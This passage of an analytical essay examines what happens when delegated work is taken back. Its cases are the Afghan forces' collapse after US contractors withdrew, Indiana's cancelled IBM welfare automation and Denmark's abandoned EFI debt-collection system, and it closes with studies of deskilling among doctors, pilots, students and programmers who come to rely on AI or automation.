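The government fell while much of its air force could still fly. The Defense Department counted 131 of the air force's 162 aircraft as usable on 31 July. That is hard to reconcile with a general failure of maintenance, although Sadat's figure covered only the Black Hawks, and a usable aircraft may have been overdue for service. On 14 August a squadron commander reached Kabul with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. He told SIGAR that after Ghani left, anyone who could fly an aircraft fled the country. Pilots flew 64 aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan that month.

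Many Afghan soldiers did not fight a final battle. SIGAR found that officials, elders and commanders gave up most districts and provinces in deals with the Taliban. In May, when the contractors had only begun to leave, 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after private talks. In June the Taliban took an important border crossing with Tajikistan without firing a shot.

Yet supply failures helped produce these deals. One elder who negotiated surrenders recalled telling soldiers that their situation was bad and no reinforcements were coming. In Ghazni province, according to a local woman, soldiers who had been surrounded for a week without food were drinking rainwater when the attack came, and they held out for an hour and a half. They had run out of supplies, so loss of morale alone does not explain their surrender. But soldiers elsewhere could hear such stories and give up while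 they still had ammunition.

The Doha agreement had hurt morale before any mechanic left. Soldiers had seen the American presence as protection against heavy losses and as a way to make their own government pay them, and some had gone unpaid for months. The Taliban told them that the Americans had secretly agreed to surrender their district, which was hard to disprove because parts of the agreement were secret.

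Corruption also weakened the army and police, though it is unclear by how much. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that at least 80 percent of the 300,000 soldiers and police on the books did not exist or had died or deserted. Some army officers replied that the pay system had largely solved this problem. SIGAR found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers in about 175,000 defence ministry records, or 4 percent. That is far below Payenda's figure, but checking for duplicates would not detect real soldiers who had deserted.

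The government had also lost much of its legitimacy. By one estimate, only 10 percent of voters turned out for the last presidential election. A former interior minister told SIGAR, "Nobody wanted to die for Ghani." Ghani replaced more than half of the district police chiefs and almost all the army's corps commanders, often choosing loyalists. Many new police chiefs had no local connections and could not rally people to defend their districts.

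### How much the evidence can apportion

In its May 2022 interim report, SIGAR called the decision to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. The final report's summary lists that decision first among several causes but no longer ranks it above the rest. Even the earlier ranking provides little evidence about the effect of technical dependence alone, because it combines the loss of mechanics with the loss of troops and the effect of both on morale.

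The sources have weaknesses too. The Defense and State Departments denied SIGAR access to their staff and mostly declined to answer its questions. SIGAR relied heavily on former Afghan officials, many of whom had taken part in the defeat and had reason to blame it on the Americans or Ghani.

In 2015, after the United States had reduced its air support and stopped advising smaller army units, the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz and an Afghan army corps collapsed in Helmand province. American forces had to return to help. The Doha agreement was still more than four years away, so it can't have caused those failures. They are good evidence that the army depended on American combat support.

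The 14 months after the Doha agreement seem to suggest the opposite. American air strikes became much rarer, but the contractors stayed and the government kept every provincial capital. It may have kept some only because the Taliban were waiting. Taliban commanders told tribal elders that they had deliberately stopped short of taking a district next to Kandahar city while peace talks continued.

The Soviet-backed Afghan government survived for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield, who offered SIGAR this comparison, credits President Mohammad Najibullah's leadership. But Soviet money and weapons kept arriving for most of that time, so the case also fits the view that a government can outlast foreign troops if it keeps receiving supplies.

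Technical dependence probably explains the speed of the collapse better than it explains the defeat. Scattered outposts that needed helicopters could not hold out for the six months Ghani was asking for to regroup. A force with its own mechanics and simpler supplies might have gained some of that time. These events do not show whether the time would have gone to fighting or to negotiating better terms.

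### What kept working under the Taliban

Parts of the civilian government survived the change of rulers. The Taliban put their own members in many senior posts but largely kept lower-ranking civil servants, according to SIGAR. The finance, health and economy ministries and the central bank continued to perform some basic functions. When the aid stopped, permanent officials could keep using the skills they had gained from two decades of training, but the donors' contract staff could not.

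Some aircraft also flew again. The Taliban claimed that about 4,300 former members of the air force, including 33 pilots, had joined them. One senior Taliban leader said they had repaired half of the aircraft the Americans had disabled at Kabul airport, while another official said they had restored only six Black Hawks. SIGAR thought the Taliban might find people who could maintain the fleet but would struggle to get parts and fuel.

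## Indiana and Denmark: taking decisions back from failed automation

In Indiana and Denmark, officials took work back from computer systems rather than from foreign administrators. Indiana began automating its welfare offices in 2007, and Denmark started using an automated system to collect public debts in 2013. Both governments abandoned their systems after about two years because the systems were visibly failing.

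### Indiana's welfare offices before IBM

Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA) decides who gets food stamps, Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and TANF (a small cash benefit for poor families with children). According to *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023), each caseworker used to have a list of families, meet them in a county office and guide them through the whole application.

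This arrangement had obvious weaknesses. Government Technology reported that the agency had to mail a client's paper file to another office if the client moved, and that clients lost out if their caseworker didn't know a programme well. Indiana FSSA's *FSSA releases details of new eligibility system* reported eight federal fines between 1990 and 2002, worth more than $60 million, for deciding food stamp claims too slowly, and said that 48 percent of clients had found it hard to reach their caseworker. But the agency was defending its decision to automate, and Wu and Meyer found that Indiana's food stamp error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

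In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies. The state still set policy and made the final decision on every claim, while the contractors processed applications and renewals. In March 2007 about 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to one of those companies, Affiliated Computer Services (ACS). The Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ reported that caseworkers had begun leaving in 2005 because they expected the governor, Mitch Daniels, to outsource their jobs.

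Like the imaginary benefits agency, Indiana kept its formal authority and gave up most of the people who prepared its decisions. Its software stored documents and shared out tasks, but people still handled the claims, so Indiana did not hand judgement to a machine as the imaginary agency did.

### How the work changed

Under the new system, clients applied online or through a call centre, and no single caseworker was responsible for a claim. Workers took tasks from a computerised queue, and a client who called twice spoke to two different people. IBM also wanted every record in electronic form, so clients had to resubmit any documents that the county offices held only on paper.

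Mistakes were tolerated less under the system than they had been by caseworkers, and clients no longer had a caseworker to help them avoid errors. Staff often treated an error on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the client then received a denial notice that did not explain the error. The number of unprocessed documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 in early 2009. Some call centre workers were so far behind that they recommended denials early to make their figures look better. According to court papers, one woman lost her Medicaid because she missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had called to explain.

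| | Before 2007 | Under IBM | Hybrid system, from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handled a case | One local caseworker | Whoever took the next task in the queue | A team assigned to the client's county |
| How clients made contact | In person | Online or through a call centre | Online, in person, or by phone to the local office |
| Where documents went | Paper files in the county office | Electronic files | Electronic files, through a central document centre |
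| Who employed the staff | The state | Mostly contractors | The state and contractors, in mixed teams |

### What the county rollout revealed

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, when the system covered 59 of the 92 counties and 48 percent of the caseload. The partial rollout gave Wu and Meyer a natural experiment. They compared changes in enrolment between the automated counties and the others, leaving out the two most populous counties, which had never been automated and were unlike the rest. Their method accounts for each county's normal level of enrolment and for statewide changes from month to month. The estimated effect is the difference that remains after a county was automated.

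The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Their food stamp enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years, through several recessions. Unemployment also followed similar trends in both after 2007, so the financial crisis is unlikely to explain the results.

One year after automation, food stamp enrolment was 15 percent lower than in the other counties, TANF enrolment 24 percent lower and Medicaid enrolment 4 percent lower. Wu and Meyer attribute most of the variation between programmes to how often people had to prove their eligibility again. TANF families did so every six months and had to report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year.

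Some of the fall in enrolment may have come from people who were not entitled to benefits. Overpayments of food stamps did fall sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. But Wu and Meyer used tax records from before automation and found that people who left the food stamp programme in the automated counties had incomes 7.9 percent lower than people who left it elsewhere. They were also more likely to be disabled. The system discouraged some better-off people from applying, but it also cut off people who badly needed help.

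Enrolment recovered unevenly. Four years after the state ended IBM's system, the TANF gap had closed, the food stamp gap had shrunk to 3 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, and Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower. The closed TANF gap is limited evidence of recovery because TANF has a lifetime limit, so most of the families enrolled in 2007 would have left by then anyway, and new families had taken their place. The estimated average loss in Medicaid enrolment loses statistical significance under a stricter test that allows for similarities between neighbouring counties.

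The timing of the recovery makes it harder to claim that the handback caused it. The food stamp gap began to close around July 2009, when IBM and the state agreed on a plan to fix the system, and it closed more slowly after IBM left. FSSA head Anne Murphy acknowledged in IBJ's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch* that IBM had improved its technology and added staff, but said claims were not moving any faster.

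The county comparison also helps to separate the effect of changing the caseworkers' employer from the effect of changing how they worked. Caseworkers in all 92 counties had moved to the contractor, but only 59 counties lost the old way of working. Wu and Meyer got similar results when they added counties just across the state border to the comparison group, which suggests that food stamp enrolment in Indiana's other 33 counties changed much as it did in neighbouring states. The change of employer therefore seems to have done little harm to enrolment while caseworkers kept meeting the same families, and most of the damage came from breaking up their work.

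### Cancelling a contract without a backup plan

In mid-2009 Murphy was threatening to cancel the contract, but she admitted to reporters, "We don't have a Plan B yet." Scott Severns, a lawyer who represented about 150 welfare clients, thought the state had made the contractors too big to fail, because they ran the system and the state could not simply order their employees to come back. He expected the state would have to build a new system while dismantling the old one. Texas had got out of a similar contract more easily in 2007, after a trial in only two counties in which thousands of children wrongly lost health coverage.

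Daniels fired IBM in October 2009, and the contract ended that December. The state took over IBM's role as manager and kept most of the subcontractors, including ACS, according to IBJ's *Indiana to launch ‘hybrid’ welfare system*. The caseworkers who knew how to decide claims were no longer on the state's payroll, but they still worked in its welfare offices. Keeping them there let the state avoid the problem Severns had described, because it didn't need to recruit and train 1,500 replacements.

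The hybrid system restored part of the link between caseworker and family that the state had lost. IBJ's *Indiana releases details of new welfare system* described teams of five to ten state and contractor employees, each responsible for cases in one county. Some staff moved from the call centres back to local offices, though only 20 did so in the first region to change, which covered ten counties. The agency paired newer workers with experienced ones so that they could learn by example. It also signed shorter, performance-based contracts directly with each company.

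The state kept some of IBM's design, including online applications, electronic files and a rule that one employee processes a claim and another approves it. Before she cancelled the contract, Murphy had ruled out a return to one caseworker per case.

### Results, delays and the bill

The hybrid began in January 2010 in the ten counties around Evansville. For a time Indiana ran three systems at once, with IBM's still in 49 counties and the original in the 33 that had never changed. Federal food stamp officials wanted two months of results from each new region before they would approve the next.

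In IBJ's *Indiana welfare chief says hybrid system succeeding*, Murphy reported that the share of new applications stuck in the backlog had fallen by at least 83 percent in the first two regions. Frank Gilbert, who had just retired after 34 years as a caseworker for the state and then a contractor, said that managers had sent extra staff to clear the backlogs there, and that the first region "got all the attention." The hybrid system may also have helped, but Gilbert's account raises doubts about whether the other regions would do as well. His career also shows why the state could recover so quickly. In 2010 it could still have newcomers work beside people who had decided claims under the old system, though those people were starting to retire.

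By autumn 2011, less than two years after IBM's contract ended, the hybrid covered every county that had used IBM's system. It also covered 13 counties that had never been automated, so automation reached more of Indiana after the handback than it had under IBM. The agency planned to move the remaining 20 counties too. IBJ's *More Indiana welfare requests being submitted online* reported that 59 percent of new clients were applying online, though some used computers in county offices with a caseworker's help. David Sklar, an advocate for clients, welcomed the human contact but thought that processing errors and frustration with the application were still keeping people off the rolls.

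The lawsuits took much longer than the repair. The state and IBM sued each other in 2010. Case Clips' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), a summary from the state's court service, records that Indiana's Supreme Court found IBM had seriously breached the contract. But the courts also made the state pay IBM $40 million for the transfer of contracts and $9.5 million for equipment. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld $128 million in damages against IBM, which left the company owing more than $70 million after subtracting what the state owed it, according to Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019).

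Most of the damages, $125 million, were for losses that followed directly from IBM's breach. Case Clips (2019) reports that one judge, dissenting in part, noted that the award rested on treating IBM's system and the hybrid as "essentially the same", although the hybrid cost more. The award is the closest figure we have for the cost of the repair, but it measures what IBM owed, not everything the state spent.

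FSSA later took more care to keep its own experts. *FSSA Utilization of Independent Contractors or Leased/Contingent Employees* (2013) required managers to follow set procedures before hiring outsiders, partly to protect the agency's skills and expertise. But the agency still relied on the company that had taken its caseworkers. IBJ reported that in 2019 Conduent, the successor to ACS, won another four years of work on benefit applications for $232 million.

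### How Denmark came to rely on EFI

Danish law makes the state responsible for collecting debts to public bodies, including local councils, once ordinary reminders have failed. The tax authority, SKAT, did this work and planned to automate much of it with a system called EFI (Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem, "a common collection system"). EFI could send notices and withhold part of a debtor's wages, so it took over more of the decisions than IBM's software had.

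EFI arrived late. In a statement to parliament that Folketinget published, the minister responsible said that debts had kept growing and that the delay had prevented planned savings. The number of people collecting debts was falling anyway. Lauritzen and Dirks (2017), in *SAU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 315*, gave parliament these figures from SKAT, in full-time staff-years:

| 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Early 2017 |
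|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,111 | 1,058 | 1,039 | 938 | 886 | 926 | 1,050 |

SKAT reorganised the work several times in this period, so the figures are not fully comparable, but they suggest a fall of about 20 percent by 2015. The biggest drop came in 2014, the year after EFI went into service, which fits the view that SKAT was relying on the system to replace people. Tight budgets were another cause. *Beretning om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring*, by parliament's auditors (Statsrevisorerne), reports that SKAT had to cope with shrinking funds and tougher efficiency targets between 2011 and 2014. When EFI was new, *SKATs forvaltning af restancer*, by the national audit office (Rigsrevisionen), noted that the resources available for debt collection were expected to have a bad effect on the amount owed.

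### Switching off debt collection

In September 2015 SKAT suspended all automatic collection, acting on a report from the government's lawyers. DKNyt reported that EFI had been collecting debts too old to be legally enforceable. Less than a week later, the newspaper Berlingske revealed a draft report by the consultancy Accenture, which concluded that some of EFI's basic faults could never be fixed. A longer legal review, which Folketinget published, covered wages withheld from people who no longer owed anything and debtors who got no warning because EFI could not find a valid address for them.

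The government decided to close the system for good. At the end of August 2015, people and companies owed public bodies 74.2 billion kroner, or about $11 billion, according to Folketinget's *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131* (2015). The tax ministry said it could not estimate how much of this was due to EFI, because many other things affect the total. But the debt came to about 84 million kroner for each of the 886 staff-years of 2015, which gives a sense of SKAT's fallback capacity.

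Stopping also caused harm. Debts expire unless the authority takes certain steps in time, and SKAT stopped taking those steps on 8 September. A law extending the deadlines did not take effect until 19 November. In findings published by Folketinget, internal auditors thought some debts had probably become unenforceable in those ten weeks, and SKAT had not worked out how many. Officials could still send demands and seize assets, but the ministry confirmed in another answer published by Folketinget that they were collecting less than before. A government that wants to be able to switch off an AI system would need to know beforehand which legal deadlines will keep running.

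Public trust suffered as well. Søren Gade, one of parliament's auditors, said that citizens were "losing faith in the tax system", according to CPH Post's *Tax authority roundly criticised* (2015).

### Why more staff were not enough

SKAT rebuilt its workforce fairly quickly. By early 2017 it had 1,050 staff-years in debt collection, about 95 percent of the 2011 figure. That total does not show whether the new staff had ever collected a debt. Even experienced collectors would have struggled, because they could not trust the records. Notes from the tax workers' union, DTS, describe errors in the information that public bodies had sent to SKAT and others that EFI had created. Someone had to sort out these errors before a computer or a person could lawfully collect the money.

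According to the same notes, SKAT could still hope to recover 28 billion kroner of the debts, about a third of the total. That implies a total of around 84 billion, roughly 10 billion more than in August 2015. EFI is not to blame for all of the other two-thirds, since many debtors cannot pay. The estimate depended on information about people's ability to pay, which SKAT needed new legal powers to gather.

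The ministry planned to replace EFI with new software, not to go back to manual collection. A temporary unit at SKAT kept collection going and cleaned up the old cases, while a separate centre worked on the new software and changes to the law. Three suppliers competed to show they could get a simple system running soon, which the ministry might then expand into a permanent one by about 2020. On that schedule, replacing EFI would take about five years, more than twice as long as SKAT had used it. In 2018 the government split SKAT into several agencies. One of them, Gældsstyrelsen, took over debt collection and has used a newer system, PSRM.

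Indiana recovered faster than Denmark partly because it could keep IBM's system running in some counties, though it was slow and often wrong, while it introduced the hybrid in others. Staff in 33 counties also still worked in the old way, so Indiana had kept practical experience that Denmark lacked. Those counties made the failure easier to see, because legislators and hospitals could compare the automated counties with places where a family still had a caseworker. If an AI system covered a whole country for decades, people could not make that comparison.

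### Better automation instead of human work

Neither government seriously tried to do without automation, and both had practical reasons. Indiana's welfare rolls grew to 1.3 million people after the financial crisis, and many clients liked applying online. Denmark had far more debt than its collectors could handle one case at a time. Officials in both places could also remember the faults of the manual system. They wanted to regain control of the automation, and in Indiana that mostly meant making a particular group of people responsible for each case.

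Indiana has since delegated other judgements. In January 2026 case managers began using an algorithm called interRAI to determine who qualifies for certain long-term care under Medicaid, and by October the state was reviewing its assessments, according to Klemann's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026). FSSA also joined a 90-day federal trial of AI that looks for Medicaid fraud, using free Oracle software, according to 96.3XKE's *Indiana FSSA to use artificial intelligence to find Medicaid fraud* (2026).

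Other states have a new financial reason to do the same. Under a recent federal law, most states with food stamp error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs themselves. The national error rate in 2025 was 10.62 percent. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia already use AI to look for errors in food stamp cases.

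## What people can still do when the automated aid is removed

Indiana could still rely on caseworkers who remembered the old system, but after twenty years of delegation, any who remained would have spent most of their careers watching software do the work. Long before generative AI existed, psychologists were studying how much people in that position can still do themselves.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) set out the basic problem in a paper on industrial control rooms. Once a machine runs a process, the operator's remaining jobs are to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what went wrong. An experienced operator can bring the process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator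 who has spent years only monitoring may control the process like a beginner.

Automation that seldom fails makes the loss of skill worse, because operators get to practise only when it fails, which is also when they need the skill. A planned handback would be easier in one way, since officials would know the date in advance, but they would have to take over all of the work and keep doing it. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's point to language models, where the usual advice is to have a person check the output. That person is also monitoring the work instead of doing it, and may slowly lose the ability to do it.

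### Two studies of colonoscopy

Some of the best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. The doctor draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so this delegation is much narrower than the benefits agency's.

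Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary of the study, that the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points. They found adenomas in about 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with the roughly 184 expected at the earlier rate.

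*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because Norway's national register records these findings and they do not require a laboratory test.

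| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Detection without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

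An odds ratio below 1 means detection fell. The confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and if it includes 1, the change could easily be chance. By that test, detection fell among the Polish doctors and did not clearly change in either Norwegian group. The less experienced Norwegians' raw detection rate rose, but their later patients were also older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Adjusting for such differences almost eliminates the rise.

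### How solid the Polish result is

The share of women among the Polish patients fell from 62 percent before the tool arrived to 55 percent afterwards. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the later detection rate. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.73 for the later period compared with the earlier one, and adjusting for differences between the patients makes the fall in detection slightly larger.

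Zhou raises two other problems that adjustment can't fix. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. If doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas, and detection would have fallen without any loss of skill.

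Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider two of the study's other results hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. The first result seems a weak objection, because the 20 percent fall is proportionally about as large as the fall in the detection rate and only just missed significance. The result for advanced adenomas is a better objection, but these adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of almost half.

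The decline was also surprisingly fast. These doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. A change in attention seems more likely. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the study suggests that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the tool. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that people's eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking it. Doctors could probably correct a habit of looking less carefully much faster than they could relearn lost knowledge.

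### What could reconcile the two studies

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss might therefore disappear once the tool is gone. The Norwegian study can't confirm this because it did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, so it could not show a loss followed by a recovery.

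A Japanese study also suggests that timing is not the whole explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Like the Polish doctors, its doctors worked with and without the tool during the same period, yet their unaided detection did not decline over three years. However, the study covered only one hospital, and gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss. Practice could also have hidden a loss among the less experienced Norwegians, who had been in their study for almost two years on average by the last phase.

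How much doctors relied on the tool may matter more than timing. The experienced Norwegians did no better with it than without it, and some of the doctors disliked its sound signal. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the tool, removing it was a weak test. Their less experienced colleagues benefited from it, but three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to judge them individually.

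The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors may have mainly missed very small growths, which would fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas. The Norwegian study counted only polyps over 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a similar loss.

Finally, the results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The confidence intervals for experienced doctors overlap, and the Norwegian study, which found "no significant loss", could not rule out a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are. That seems right, and a modest loss among doctors who come to rely on the tool is plausible but unproven.

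### Pilots who fly mostly on automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different systems and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

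The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. They did not make significantly more errors during arrival and landing approach when they flew by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they did worse with some of the automation on than with none, missing 12 of 32 speed targets compared with 2 of 32.

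The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. Nearly all of them could still tune the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged when to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the sequence without an error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced faults. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they did not reliably respond correctly. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude, although working altimeters were in view. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times.

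All 16 pilots had learned the older navigation methods thoroughly but no longer practised them, so forgetting is the natural explanation. But nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the study did not measure a decline directly. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe provides better evidence of forgetting. Researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Their hand skills lasted, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

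In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. These results are compatible with the more reassuring finding from Casner and colleagues, who counted only serious errors, whereas this study measured small deviations from the ideal path. A pilot can become less precise and still land safely. The airlines had not assigned pilots to long-haul routes at random, though, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

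Deciding a benefit claim is much more like navigating a plane than handling its controls, because the official has to remember which step comes next, notice when a document doesn't fit and find out why. If the pattern in aviation carries over, officials would lose these skills sooner than they would forget how to fill in the forms.

Watching the automation closely may protect some of this ability. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. This is only a correlation, and poor navigators may simply be more prone to mind-wandering. Still, it suggests that Japan's rule requiring officials to understand what the AI produces could preserve skill if they follow its reasoning, but much less if they skim and approve.

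The closest match to government office work is a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, described in Scientific American. The accountants had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Practising with an AI that gives the answers

The doctors, pilots and accountants had learned their jobs before an aid took over part of the work. Experiments with learners test what happens when people have the aid from the start.

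Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high school students practise a new mathematical topic without AI, with a chatbot that would solve the problems for them, or with a version designed to act as a tutor. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better than the unaided group during practice but worse on a later test without AI. The chatbot had done the practice that would have taught them the topic. Students with the tutor version did no worse than the unaided group on the test.

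Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among working programmers. They recruited 52 people who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

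The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. That gap is worrying for anyone who hopes to keep people as a check on AI, because checkers most need to be able to find errors. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so experience did not protect them when the material was new.

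How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants had the AI write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, took about two and a half minutes longer and averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with.

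Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first trial run, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. An agency that wanted its staff to practise unaided could expect the same problem.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI also makes people less willing to try, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve.

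After losing the AI, people solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group, and skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could easily pass that test with an AI. The AI group may therefore have included more of these people than the control group did.

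The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank, with people who had lost the AI solving 71 percent of the problems and the control group 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI solved 76 percent of the problems, against 89 percent in the control group, and skipped more, as in the first experiment. Unaided performance therefore suffered in all three experiments, but the evidence on persistence, as measured by skipping, is less consistent.

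In the second experiment, most of the harm was among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Some of that difference may exist because more capable or determined people chose to ask for hints. The 37 people who had the AI available but reported not using it solved 89 percent, well above the control group's 77 percent. An unused AI can't have taught them anything, so the more capable or determined people had probably chosen to ignore it.

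The participants had missed some practice, though 15 minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions, and the work probably felt harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers lead people to expect a task to take seconds, so doing it unaided feels like more effort than before. They tested people immediately, and the effect might have worn off by the next day. If it didn't, it could matter for a handback, because officials who find the work tedious would press for the AI's return even if they could do the work themselves.

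Performance with AI is also a poor guide to performance without it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could buy help from an AI. Scores from the middle period overestimated how well people who bought help would do alone afterwards, and underestimated how well the others would do. People who spent more time thinking before asking for help improved more. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small and statistically weak, but the result still gives a practical reason to measure how well an agency can work with the AI switched off.

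### Losing a skill and never having it

The studies of doctors and pilots concern deskilling, while the experiments with students and programmers are closer to never-skilling. The two bodies of evidence have different weaknesses, so it is risky to combine them and conclude that AI damages experts and beginners alike. The deskilling studies cover real professionals, but few are controlled experiments. The experiments on never-skilling are good, but they cover short lessons, and no one has followed a group of newcomers through a career.

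People have discussed never-skilling most in medicine. Cottingham (2026) describes how students may fail to develop clinical reasoning, or to learn when to distrust AI, if it supplies the answers. A review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, adds that trainees may learn the AI's mistakes as facts. But Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, cautions that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. The Norwegian colonoscopy study can't provide it, because every doctor in the study had performed at least 100 examinations before it began.

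People predicted that calculators would weaken students' mathematical skills, and they were mostly wrong, which gives some reason to doubt similar predictions about AI. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved these skills on the whole. But a calculator leaves the student to decide which calculation to do, while a chatbot can make that decision too. The Bastani experiment fits both views, since the chatbot that gave answers harmed learning and the tutor did not.

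Never-skilling can also happen without anyone using AI badly. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* notes that companies are already hiring fewer of the junior workers it affects. A country could lose its supply of new experts this way.

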